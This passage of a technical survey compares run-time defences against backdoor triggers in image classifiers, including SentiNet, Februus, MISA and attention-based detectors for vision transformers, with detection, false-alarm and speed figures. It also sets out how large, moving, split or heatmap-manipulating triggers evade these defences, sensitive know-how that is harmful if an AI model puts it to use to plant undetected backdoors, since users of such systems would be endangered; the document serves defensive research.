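In these experiments, about half of the images contained a trigger. In use, almost none would, and this changes the meaning of an alarm. Let *p* be the share of inputs that carry a working trigger, *d* the detection rate and *q* the share of clean images that the detector flags. The share of alarms that are real attacks is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

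Suppose 100 inputs in 100,000 carry a trigger that fools the network, so *p* = 0.001 and the other 99,900 inputs are clean. With the published rates, the results would be:

| Setting | Attacks detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned face network | 99 | 300 | 25% |
| Printed patch on video | 94 | 9,800 | 0.9% |
| Trojaned road-sign detector | 85 | 13,000 | 0.6% |

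Even in the most favourable setting, three in four alarms are false. If attacks were a thousand times rarer, at one input in a million, the face setting would produce about 3,000 false alarms for each real one.

The figure of 300 is very uncertain because it is based on a single flagged photograph. One in 400 is exactly 0.25%, which would give 250 false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.006% to 1.4%, or from 6 false alarms to 1,400. False alarms were uncommon on these faces, but the experiment was too small to estimate their rate precisely.

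Whether these false alarm rates are tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. One false alarm per 400 visitors is a minor nuisance at a door, but one per eight stop signs would be a serious problem for a car. A person who has to review 150 false alarms for every real one will soon start ignoring the alarms.

### Speed

Chou and colleagues estimate that SentiNet adds about 2.5 seconds per image: about 2 seconds for selective search, 0.4 seconds for Grad-CAM and 0.1 seconds for classifying the pasted images. The last figure is what they would expect from an efficient implementation. Their own implementation took about 2.5 seconds for that step, which brings the measured total to nearly 5 seconds.

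The allowance of 0.1 seconds also assumes that a graphics processor can classify a batch of images in the time it needs for one. With three candidate regions, 100 clean images and two measurements per region, a single input requires a batch of 600 images. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises most run-time detectors for this kind of extra computation, because they make many altered copies of every input.

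Doan and colleagues, comparing SentiNet with their own defence, report a much higher figure, around 23.3 seconds. The two estimates differ by a factor of nine, so implementation and hardware evidently matter a great deal. Chou and colleagues consider 2.5 seconds acceptable for face recognition but possibly impractical for autonomous driving. A wait of 23.3 seconds would be inconvenient even for face recognition at a door.

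Replacing selective search would save the most time. Neural networks that propose regions can process an image in as little as 0.02 seconds, but Chou and colleagues rejected them because an attacker can use perturbations to control where the proposed regions fall. Sliding a window across the image is safer, but it saves time only if the windows are large, and large windows tend to contain several classes.

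### Triggers outside SentiNet's reach

SentiNet's safeguard against flagging large harmless objects makes large triggers harder to detect. As a trigger grows, the noise that replaces it hides more of each test image, so *C* falls and the attack starts to look like an ordinary object that merely covers much of the image. Chou and colleagues made patches of different sizes partly transparent and found that those above about 35% of the image could fall below the detection boundary while still fooling the network 90% of the time. They note that a picture of a real toaster also produces the answer "toaster" if it is large enough, which makes it unclear what should count as an attack at that size.

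SentiNet would miss a patch that works only on particular images, such as a pattern that makes the network classify one photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Grad-CAM could highlight the patch perfectly, but pasting it onto the 100 test images would change the network's answer on few of them, so SentiNet would classify it as harmless. Chou and colleagues suggest that catching such patches would require looking at the activity of the network's neurons as well as its answers. They also expect difficulty with malicious objects in several disconnected pieces, despite the good result with two patches, and propose Grad-CAM++ as a possible remedy.

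This test works only if the mask contains the trigger. If an attacker can move the heatmap elsewhere, SentiNet will paste a harmless region onto its test images and detect nothing. Chou and colleagues tried to move the heatmap with specially computed patches and had little success, but they did not alter the network itself, which an attacker who controls training can do.

Chou and colleagues suggest that the same mask could also help the system classify the image despite the trigger. The system would fill the highlighted region of the original image with the inert pattern and report the label that the network then gives the image. On a trojaned stop sign, this would cover the flower and leave most of the octagon visible, so the system might still recognise the sign.

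## Removing the highlighted region and repainting the image

Covering the highlighted region with noise, as Chou and colleagues suggest, removes the trigger but also hides part of the image. Doan and colleagues found that cutting out the region and classifying the rest lowered accuracy by as much as 10%. Their defence, Februus, fills the cut-out region with a plausible guess at what was behind the trigger, and the trojaned network then classifies the repaired image. Februus does this to every input, without first testing for a trigger.

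### From heatmap to repaired image

The classifier first predicts a class for the image. Februus then computes the Grad-CAM heatmap for that class and replaces the parts of the image where the heatmap exceeds a threshold with a neutral colour. A second network, the generator, paints over those parts. The classifier's prediction for the repaired image is the final output.

If the trigger is a flower on a stop sign, Februus should cut out the flower and perhaps some of the red around it. The generator then fills the gap with more of the sign. The network still contains the trojan, but it should classify the image as a stop sign because the trigger is gone.

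Februus skips SentiNet's search for other classes in the image. If the heatmap covers both a trigger and the face next to it, Februus removes both and relies on the generator to rebuild the face. A clean image also loses its highest-scoring region, which is usually part of the object the network was recognising.

### Training the generator

Doan and colleagues train the generator as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN). They grey out regions of random size, shape and position in clean images, and the generator has to fill them in. Two other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell the repaired images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce repairs that they score as real.

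The global discriminator receives the whole image and can detect a fill that doesn't match its surroundings, such as a patch where the edge of the octagon breaks off. The local discriminator receives only the filled region, so it can detect blurred texture and other flaws that hardly affect the whole image. Februus needs the discriminators only during training.

Let *x* be a clean image, *M* a mask that is 1 in the removed region and 0 elsewhere, and *x̃* the generator's repaired image. Training adjusts the generator to minimise the average of

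‖*M* ⊙ (*x̃* − *x*)‖ − γ (*D*_global(*x̃*) + *D*_local(*x̃*))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so the first term measures the error inside the hole only. *D*_global and *D*_local are the discriminators' scores, which are higher for images that look real, and γ sets their weight. With the first term alone, the generator would tend to paint a blur, because the average of several plausible fills avoids large errors at any pixel. With the scores alone, it could paint something realistic but wrong, such as a 5 where a speed-limit sign had an 8. Even with both terms, the generator can only paint what usually appears in such a place, so it cannot reliably restore the one digit that distinguishes two signs if the hole covers it.

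The training needs clean images of the same kind as those the system will receive, but no labels, because the original image shows what the fill should be. Doan and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot interfere with the training. *HaS-Nets* (2020), which proposes a different backdoor defence, lists the difficulty of training GANs among Februus's limitations.

### Choosing how much to remove

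A lower threshold removes a larger region, so the whole trigger is more likely to disappear, but the generator has to reconstruct more of the image. Doan and colleagues set the threshold once for each task, before deployment, at the lowest value that keeps the accuracy loss on held-out clean images below 2%.

Suppose a network is 97% accurate on the held-out images without Februus. With Februus, its accuracy is 96.5% at a threshold of 0.8, 95.6% at 0.7 and 93% at 0.6. The defender would choose 0.7, because 0.6 lowers accuracy by four percentage points. A defender more worried about attacks could accept a larger loss of accuracy and remove more of each image.

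The rule limits the damage to clean images, but the defender can't use it to tell how well Februus will stop an attack, because they have no triggered images to test. The rule also requires labels for the held-out images to measure accuracy, so only the repainting stage works without labels.

Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, show how much the threshold matters. They ran Februus on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR10, with two newer heatmap methods in place of Grad-CAM. One was Grad-CAM++. The other was XGrad-CAM, which averages the gradients in each feature map but gives more weight to cells where the map is active. These are their results for a trigger consisting of one coloured pixel:

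| Heatmap method | Threshold | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 93.7% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.6 | 92.0% | 85.7% | 7.8% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.7 | 92.8% | 78.5% | 16.2% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.8 | 93.3% | 62.9% | 33.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.6 | 74.7% | 91.2% | 0.9% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.7 | 85.1% | 90.8% | 2.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.8 | 90.8% | 66.0% | 29.5% |

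A defender who followed the 2% rule would have to reject all three Grad-CAM++ settings and choose XGrad-CAM at 0.6, which lets 7.8% of attacks succeed. Grad-CAM++ at 0.6 stops nearly all attacks, but it causes the network to misclassify a quarter of clean images.

### Results on four tasks

Doan and colleagues tested Februus on CIFAR10, 43 kinds of German traffic sign (GTSRB), 62 kinds of Belgian traffic sign (BTSR) and photographs of 170 people from VGGFace2. They poisoned 10% of the training images for each network and added the triggers digitally. The trigger was a flower on CIFAR10 and the Belgian signs, a Post-it on the German signs, and a flag badge or facial tattoo in the photographs of people. Without Februus, the attack succeeded every time on all four tasks.

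| Task | Threshold | Clean images, without Februus | Clean images, with Februus | Triggered images, with Februus | Attack success rate, with Februus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.7 | 90.79% | 90.18% | 90.08% | 0.25% |
| GTSRB | 0.8 | 96.78% | 95.13% | 96.64% | 0.00% |
| BTSR | 0.5 | 97.04% | 95.60% | 96.98% | 0.12% |
| VGGFace2 | 0.7 | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.78% | 0.00% |

The columns for clean and triggered images give the share that the network labelled correctly. With Februus, the network was almost as accurate on triggered images as it had been on clean images without Februus. This is a stronger result than a low attack success rate, because a defence could also lower that rate by making the images unrecognisable.

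Removing and repainting the highlighted region raised the error rate on clean traffic sign images by about half, from 3.22% to 4.87% on GTSRB and from 2.96% to 4.40% on BTSR. Doan and colleagues describe the effect on clean images as small variations in performance, but the increase on GTSRB amounts to about 208 more misread signs among the 12,630 test images.

Februus also did worse on clean signs than on signs with a trigger, probably because of where the heatmap peaks. On a triggered sign it peaks on the sticker, which already hides part of the sign, so removing that region loses little more of it. On a clean sign it peaks on whatever identifies the sign, perhaps a digit, which the generator may then repaint incorrectly.

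Sun and colleagues found a much larger gap of this kind on faces. With XGrad-CAM and a ResNet-50 network, Februus lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 95.5% to 65.5%, while the network identified 89.5% of triggered photographs correctly. On a VGG-16 network, the type Doan and colleagues used for faces, clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 81.3%, and 17.7% of attacks still succeeded.

The results on CIFAR10 also depended on the type of network. With Grad-CAM++, the attack success rate was 1.5% on the small network that Doan and colleagues used, but 6.1% on ResNet-18. VGG-16 labelled only 77.5% of triggered images correctly.

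Sun and colleagues used the generators that Doan and colleagues had released, but different heatmap methods and triggers, so their tests do not exactly repeat the original experiments. They tried only three thresholds and, for each attack, reported the one with the best average accuracy on clean and triggered images. A defender who did not know the attack could not choose the threshold this way, so the choice favours Februus. Even so, the results suggest that the near-perfect figures depend on tuning the heatmap method, threshold and generator to a particular network.

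### Several triggers, and triggers in pieces

Doan and colleagues also tried more complicated attacks on the face network:

| Attack | Attack success rate, without Februus | Attack success rate, with Februus | Accuracy on triggered images, with Februus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two triggers with the same target | 100% | 0.01% | 91.28% |
| Several triggers, each with its own target | 100% | 0.04% | 91.80% |
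| One trigger in several pieces | 100% | 0.32% | 91.42% |
| Trigger that works only on some people | 97.95% | 15.24% | 83.61% |

Using several triggers did little to weaken the defence, because Februus processes each image separately and keeps no record of known triggers. In the first attack, either a Vietnamese or a British flag badge made the network predict the same target person.

When a trigger is split into pieces, Februus's heatmap has to highlight every piece and its generator has to fill several holes. In Doan and colleagues' tests of split triggers, which they illustrate with a two-piece example, almost none of the attacks succeeded. Sun and colleagues used a trigger made of four small checkerboards, one in each corner of a CIFAR10 image. With Februus applied, the attack still succeeded 33.9% of the time using XGrad-CAM and 10.4% using Grad-CAM++. The Grad-CAM++ version also reduced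 clean accuracy from 94.5% to 83.3%.

### Triggers that work only on some classes

The hardest case for Februus on the face network was a partial, or source-specific, trojan. Doan and colleagues trained the network to react to the trigger only when it appeared on 50 of the 170 people. Februus reduced the attack success rate on those people from 97.95% to 15.24%. A lower threshold would have reduced it further but would also have lowered accuracy.

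They do not explain why Februus did worse here. One possibility is that the network has to recognise both the trigger and the person before it gives the target answer. The prediction would then depend partly on the face, so the heatmap would spread over the face and the trigger would stand out less. This would be a problem for any defence that relies on the trigger dominating the image. However, the trigger also worked on up to 17.7% of images of people outside the chosen group.

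### Triggers that move or change

Doan and colleagues report that Grad-CAM found triggers wherever they placed them. They support this with pictures of successful removals but do not give a success rate for moved triggers.

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) tested Februus against a harder kind of attack, in which the trigger's pattern and position both vary from image to image. On CIFAR10, Februus reduced the success rates of three such attacks from 100% to only 80.5%, 81.7% and 72%, compared with 0.25% for a fixed trigger.

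Grad-CAM does not seem to have missed these triggers entirely, since the sample heatmaps in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks* mainly highlight the trigger. Februus may have removed too small a region and left enough of the trigger to activate the trojan. The network could also be part of the reason. These attacks used VGG-19, while Doan and colleagues had prepared Februus for a smaller network, and the 0.25% for a fixed trigger is identical to their published result. The comparison therefore may not isolate the effect of varying the trigger.

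Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness with triggers made of coloured curves that differed from image to image and were often broken into fragments. On CIFAR10, 68.1% of these attacks still succeeded when the defence used XGrad-CAM, and 35.9% when it used Grad-CAM++.

### Large triggers

To test large triggers, Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it on the German signs. Accuracy began to fall when the trigger covered more than about 14% of the image. At 25%, only 1.93% of attacks succeeded, but accuracy had fallen to 80.61%. Februus still removed the trigger, but the generator could no longer rebuild the sign reliably.

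Such a large trigger is of little use to an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, but of more use to one who would accept any wrong answer, since the network misclassifies about one sign in five. Some of these errors would occur even without a trojan or a defence, because a sticker that size hides much of the sign. Doan and colleagues also point out that people would notice the sticker.

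This problem is worse for a faint trigger spread over the whole image. *HaS-Nets* argues that the heatmap would then highlight too much of the picture for a GAN to reconstruct.

### Run time

Februus adds 6.32 milliseconds per image on CIFAR10 and 29.86 milliseconds on the face network, averaged over 100 images on a desktop graphics card. The added time for the traffic-sign networks falls between these figures. For each input, Februus computes one heatmap, runs the generator once and classifies the image once more, whereas SentiNet classifies hundreds of altered images.

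Februus is about 800 times faster than SentiNet by Doan and colleagues' timing of SentiNet, and about 80 times faster by Chou and colleagues' own estimate. Either way, it is fast enough for some uses where SentiNet is too slow, such as self-driving cars, for which Doan and colleagues cite 100 milliseconds as an acceptable delay. Their test images were at most 224 pixels wide, but a car would normally crop the sign from the camera picture first, and the crops in one sign-recognition system they cite are 13 to 250 pixels wide.

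### Removal compared with detection

Februus returns a classification for every image, so nobody has to review alarms. Unlike SentiNet's pasting test, it does not require the trigger to work on other images. Its drawback is that it also alters every clean image, and most images are clean.

In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 inputs carry a trigger. At the rates measured on GTSRB, Februus would stop all 100 attacks, and the network would read about 97 of those signs correctly. The network would also misread about 1,650 more of the 99,900 clean signs than without Februus. At the rates measured on road signs, SentiNet would detect 85 attacks and raise 13,000 false alarms. The two experiments used different networks and signs, so this comparison is approximate. On the face network, Februus would cause only about 70 extra errors.

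An extra error can be worse than a false alarm because nobody knows it has happened. A wrong heatmap can also cause errors that nobody notices. If it highlights the wrong region of a triggered image, Februus removes a harmless part, leaves the trigger in place and returns the attacker's answer as if it were normal. Attackers can cause this deliberately. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that trojans which also control the heatmap can bypass Februus. Doan and colleagues could mislead Grad-CAM by adding noise to the whole image, although strong noise also stopped the trigger from working.

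Februus already computes the network's predictions before and after repainting, so it could give some warning by comparing them. A changed prediction would suggest that the removed region had determined the original one. But the prediction also changes for some clean images, so this check would bring back false alarms.

Later defences have similar trade-offs. Sun and colleagues' own method, BDMAE, replaces Grad-CAM with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing patches of an image. BDMAE hides random patches, repaints them, and looks for places where the repainted image differs from the original or where repainting changes the classifier's prediction. It needs no access to the classifier's internals, but it still has to find the trigger.

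Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested BDMAE on CIFAR10 in *SemPurify*. It reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.66% when the trigger was a small patch, but only from 99.62% to 97.00% when the trigger was a faint cartoon blended into the whole image. They note that BDMAE's repaired images can look very close to the originals because the trigger is still there. Someone inspecting the output might therefore think a failed repair had worked.

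DataElixir, a defence in the same comparison, first checks for suspicious images and repairs only those. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, it barely changed accuracy on clean images. But any trigger that its detector misses reaches the classifier intact, and 96.66% of attacks that used a pattern of faint noise still succeeded.

Yu and colleagues' own defence, SemPurify, blurs and restores the entire image, so it doesn't need to find the trigger. It kept the average attack success rate between 1.19% and 3.18% on three datasets. On German traffic signs, however, it reduced average clean accuracy from 98.08% to 90.81%, a much larger loss than Doan and colleagues reported for Februus. According to *ODPure* (2026), the problem with restoring whole images at a fixed strength is that weak processing leaves the trojan working, while strong processing destroys details the network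 needs.

In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) test each region before removing it. Their defence, TRIM, divides the image into segments, excludes the largest ones, and repaints the others one at a time. If repainting a segment changes the network's prediction, TRIM marks that segment for removal. It then repaints all the marked segments together in the original image. Across five attacks on CIFAR10, TRIM reduced the average attack success rate from 97.94% to 3.77%.

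Even with each region tested, average accuracy on clean images still fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. The false positive rate was between 2.9% and 6.2% in the four settings for which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report it. The test can also miss triggers when an image contains two and either is enough to activate the trojan, because removing one leaves the model's answer unchanged. Each repaint takes about 0.02 seconds with a simple algorithm that spreads neighbouring colours into the hole, and 5.87 seconds with a diffusion model, which generates detailed new content.

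## Other run-time detectors that read attributions or attention

SentiNet and Februus use a heatmap only to choose which part of an image to test or remove. Other defences look for signs of a trigger in the heatmap itself, in the network's activations, or in a transformer's attention weights. Defences that read attention weights matter because many newer image models are transformers, which lack the convolutional feature maps that Grad-CAM uses.

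### MISA: checking whether the heatmap looks normal

Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, argue that a trigger should produce a heatmap unlike those of clean images. Their detector uses attribution maps, which score each feature's contribution to the prediction. A feature can be a pixel or a value in one of the network's inner layers, so these maps can be much finer than a Grad-CAM heatmap. The definition they start from, called integrated gradients, gives feature *i* the score

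*a*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*s*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

Here *x* is the image, *b* is a baseline such as a black image, and *s* is the score of the predicted class. The formula averages each pixel's gradient as the image changes gradually from *b* to *x*, then multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. For example, if the score is 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, the baseline is black, and the image has pixel values 1 and 2, the attributions are 3 and 2, which add up to the score of 5. In their experiments, Kiourti and colleagues used DeepSHAP, another method that compares an image with a baseline.

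MISA then works in three stages:

1. It computes the attribution map for the predicted class.
2. A one-class support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained only on maps from clean images, decides whether the new map is abnormal.
3. If so, MISA extracts the features that score more than two standard deviations above the map's mean. It inserts them into 100 clean images of other classes and raises an alarm if at least half of those images change to the suspicious label.

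MISA begins with the pixels. If they give no alarm, it repeats the procedure on each inner layer in turn.

The third stage resembles SentiNet's pasting test, but SentiNet does not check whether the heatmap is unusual. MISA can also transplant inner-layer values, which need not correspond to any one region of the picture. It has no equivalent of SentiNet's second measurement, which uses an inert pattern to check whether a region changes the prediction only by covering the rest of the image.

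Despite its name, short for "misattributions", MISA gets most of its evidence from the transplant test rather than from the SVM's abnormality check. The SVM alone flags about 70% of clean images, because Kiourti and colleagues set it to treat up to 70% of its clean training maps as outliers. On 23 traffic-sign networks, skipping the SVM raised the detection rate from 97.8% to 99.4%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 12.7% to 19.1%.

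MISA was tested on 409 trojaned networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST), CIFAR10 and German traffic signs (GTSRB). Some networks reacted to one fixed trigger, and others to a set of triggers that varied in pattern and position.

| Dataset | Fixed triggers detected | Clean images flagged | Varying triggers detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
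| MNIST | 90.8% | 0.5% | 96.4% | 0.4% |
| Fashion MNIST | 97.6% | 27.7% | 98.5% | 21.2% |
| CIFAR10 | 98.6% | 15.0% | 100.0% | 14.4% |
| GTSRB | 99.3% | 18.7% | 99.9% | 19.1% |

MISA detected varying triggers at least as well as fixed ones, whereas Februus handled varying triggers poorly in other researchers' tests. But MISA's false alarm rates are high on every dataset except MNIST. If 100 of 100,000 traffic-sign images carried a fixed trigger, MISA would detect about 99 of them and raise about 18,700 false alarms, compared with 13,000 for SentiNet at its published rate on road signs.

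The inner layers account for both the wide coverage and most of the false alarms:

| Trigger | Detected from pixels | Detected from inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of 3 by 3 pixels | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| Patch of 8 by 8 pixels | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Scattered pixels | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Instagram filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| *Clean images flagged* | *2.8%* | *14.7%* |

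An Instagram filter changes the whole picture rather than one group of pixels, but it can still produce a distinctive set of inner-layer values. Ordinary objects can too. Values in deeper layers represent the class more directly, so transplanting the strongest values from a harmless stop sign could easily make the network classify other images as "stop". This may explain the extra false alarms, although Kiourti and colleagues did not test it. Detection also depended heavily on the layer used. On the traffic-sign networks, the detector caught 98.9% of triggered images at layer 12 but only 0.2% at layer 20.

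On one traffic-sign network with a square trigger, MISA's detection rate fell from 100% to 70.7% when Grad-CAM heatmaps replaced its attribution maps. The MISA paper presents this as a comparison with the Grad-CAM defences, but it is weak evidence about SentiNet or Februus because it covers a single network and the Grad-CAM version also lacked MISA's SVM.

MISA takes 93 to 290 milliseconds per image, about 91 times as long as classification alone. Kiourti and colleagues expect that training the network to give the trigger low attributions would make an attack much less successful, but they left testing this to future work.

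### AntidoteRT: neuron values for detection, heatmaps for repair

*AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) detects triggers from neuron values and uses a heatmap only to repair the image. It needs labelled test images, including some with the trigger. Before deployment, AntidoteRT runs these images through the network and records the neuron values in the last layer before the output. A decision-tree algorithm then finds rules that separate correct from incorrect predictions, such as "neuron 5 is above 2.1 and neuron 9 is at most 0.4". The trigger causes most of a trojaned network's errors on these images, so AntidoteRT takes the label with the best-supported error rule to be the target class. It flags any later input that satisfies one of the error rules for that class.

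To find the trigger, AntidoteRT averages the Grad-CAM++ heatmaps of all test images that satisfy a rule and scales the average to sum to 1. It does the same for the correctly classified images, then subtracts the second map from the first. Pixels that matter for both groups cancel out, and the highest remaining values should mark the trigger. When an input satisfies the rule, AntidoteRT sets those pixels to zero and classifies the image again.

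The mask is therefore ready before deployment and adds almost nothing to the run time, but it covers the same pixels in every image. In the main experiments, the trigger was always a white square in the lower right corner, which is the easiest case for a fixed mask. If the trigger moved, it might still be detectable from the neuron values, but the mask would not cover it.

AntidoteRT's results depend on how many triggered images the defender has. Usman and colleagues gave it either 25% or 1% of the triggered images they had set aside for preparation (1,250 or 50 images on MNIST).

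| Dataset | Detected (25%) | Correct after repair (25%) | Detected (1%) | Correct after repair (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.5% | 85.8% | 54.2% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 83.1% | 62.3% | 75.8% | 47.8% |
| GTSRB | 95.4% | 93.5% | 91.8% | 70.6% |

AntidoteRT flagged at most 1.7% of clean images, far fewer than MISA on the harder datasets. However, its task is easier because it has already been exposed to the trigger, so a defender who has only clean images can't use it.

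Usman and colleagues also tried an attack that gives the whole picture the colours of a sunset. AntidoteRT detected 88.3% of these images, but masking recovered the right label for only 4.6%, since there was no patch to cover. A second set of rules, trained to predict the original label from the neuron values, raised this to 20.6%. Random guessing on the detected images would have given about 10%. Preparation took up to 23 minutes, and each input took about 0.07 seconds after that.

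### NeuronInspect: looking for the trigger before deployment

Heatmaps can also reveal a trojan when no trigger is present. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) inspects a trained network using only clean images. It computes a heatmap for every output class, not only the predicted one. A trojaned network has learned to respond to a trigger in a certain place, so the target class's heatmap may highlight that place even when the trigger is absent.

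NeuronInspect uses input gradients with the negative values removed, rather than Grad-CAM. It measures three properties of each class's heatmaps:

- **Compactness** is the sum of all the values, which is low when only a small area lights up.
- **Smoothness** comes from a filter that compares each pixel with its neighbours, and the result is low when the highlighted pixels form a patch.
- **Persistence** compares the masks for different clean images. For two images it counts the pixels that are in one mask but not the other, so identical masks give zero.

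NeuronInspect computes a weighted sum of the three measurements for each class and looks for an unusually low total. It divides the class's distance below the median by the typical distance from the median, and flags the class if this anomaly index exceeds 2.

On GTSRB, Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava varied the trigger's pattern, position and size to make 20 trojaned configurations. NeuronInspect identified the target class in all 20, with indices between 3.04 and 4.03. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs possible triggers, identified exactly the right class in 11 and missed every trigger of 14 by 14 pixels. NeuronInspect took 54 seconds per model, compared with 557 for Neural Cleanse. NeuronInspect also detected a translucent trigger covering the whole image, but only narrowly, with an index of 2.24.

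Persistence contributed most to detection. When tested separately, compactness and smoothness each gave an index below 2, while persistence gave 2.9 but also wrongly flagged two classes. The false alarm rate is unknown because the experiments included only one clean model per dataset. The clean MNIST model had an index of 1.77, not far below the threshold.

Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava object that a defence like SentiNet detects an attack too late, after it has already arrived. The objection is only partly fair, since a run-time detector can reject the image before the system acts on it.

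### Why Grad-CAM needs extra choices on transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, a standard model, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patch tokens. The model adds one more, the CLS token, which collects information from the patches and which the model uses to make its prediction. Each layer updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from the others. These weights are called attention weights, and each layer computes several sets of them in parallel, in units called attention heads.

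Attention weights describe how the network mixes information. They do not by themselves measure whether a patch raised the score of a particular class, as a Grad-CAM heatmap is supposed to do. Applying Grad-CAM to a transformer is possible, but Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, show that the name no longer identifies a single calculation. The user has to choose:

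- what replaces the feature maps, such as the tokens, the attention weights or the output of another step in the layer
- which layer to use
- whether the weights come from the CLS token's gradient or from the average gradient over the patches
- whether to combine the heads before or after replacing negative values with zero

The user must also remove the CLS token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image, and arrange the other values in a grid. Whether the user combines the heads before or after removing negative values can determine whether a patch appears at all. If two heads give a patch the values 2 and −2, adding them first gives 0, but removing the negative value first gives 2.

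Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible heatmaps for a single ViT-B/16. Some of their examples highlight the object and others its surroundings. The last layer, which Grad-CAM usually uses, can be a poor choice because only the CLS token goes on to the final classification step. Patch tokens at the end of that layer have no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero and a map weighted by them is nearly blank.

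Published work rarely explains these choices. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. Only 26 justified their version or cited earlier work that did, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. In 23 papers the heatmap was part of a larger method, as it is in a trojan defence, so an unstated choice could change the method's results as well as the heatmap. Anyone who moves SentiNet or Februus to a transformer has to choose a version of the heatmap and check that it finds triggers before relying on the published detection rates.

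### Blocking the most highlighted patch

In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) tested a simple defence that finds the highest point of the heatmap, covers the area around it with a black square, and classifies the image again. They used Grad-CAM for convolutional networks and GradRollout for transformers. GradRollout multiplies attention weights by the gradients of the class score and averages the results over the heads.

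The attack was demanding because the poisoned training images looked normal and had the correct labels, so the trigger never appeared in training. Subramanya and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each network on ImageNet data that included 600 poisoned images, 0.05% of the total. They averaged the results over ten pairs of original and target classes.

| Network | Attack success rate before blocking | After blocking | Accuracy on clean images before | After blocking |
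|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| CaiT | 83.9% | 31.0% | 85.3% | 74.2% |
| VGG-16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |

Blocking reduced the attack's success on the first three networks, which all use attention. On ViT-Base, it also raised the share of triggered images classified correctly from 21.4% to 66%. On the ResNets, blocking did not help and lowered clean accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

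The position of the black square explains much of the difference. Subramanya and colleagues measured how well the square overlapped the trigger by dividing their shared area by the total area they covered, so a perfect match scores 1. The score was 0.47 for ViT-Base and 0.66 for CaiT, but 0.19 for VGG-16 and 0.04 for ResNet-50. Subramanya and colleagues attribute the poorer results to the convolutional architecture, because two other heatmap methods did no better than Grad-CAM on ResNet-18.

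That conclusion is too broad, because Grad-CAM found triggers well on convolutional networks in the SentiNet and Februus experiments. *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that such methods work when the trigger appears openly in the training data. The trigger was also small, at 30 by 30 pixels. In an image 224 pixels wide, it would fill less than one cell of a ResNet's 7-by-7 grid, but about 3.5 cells of a 14-by-14 grid like VGG-16's. But resolution can't be the whole explanation, since VGG-16 still did much worse than ViT-Base.

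The later paper also suggests that attention makes trojans easier to plant. Replacing the attention layers of a small transformer with simpler ones reduced the average attack success rate from 50.9% to 37.4% and clean accuracy from 78.2% to 72.7%.

Blocking doubles the time per image because the network processes each image twice. It also assumes the defender roughly knows the trigger's size. The black square worked best when it matched the trigger exactly, but almost every size between 10 and 70 pixels was better than no defence.

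### DetectViT: comparing attention heads

DetectViT, by Huang, Li and colleagues, reads attention weights, without gradients or a class score. For each head in each layer, it takes the CLS token's attention weights over the patches and scales them to add up to 1. On clean images, different heads usually concentrate on different places, but to a similar degree. A trigger can disturb this pattern.

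A conspicuous patch draws nearly all the attention heads to the same place. DetectViT measures this agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two heads distribute their attention identically and 0 when they attend to entirely different patches. It averages the similarity over all pairs of heads in each layer and uses the highest average as its consistency score.

A faint pattern over the whole image affects the heads unequally, so some concentrate on a few patches while others spread their attention widely. DetectViT measures each head's spread by its entropy:

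*E* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the head's attention on patch *i*. The second score is the variance of *E* across the heads of a layer, again taken at the layer with the highest value.

The following invented example has two heads and four patches:

| Image | First head | Second head | Similarity | Variance of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.31 | 0 |
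| Patch trigger | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Faint trigger | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

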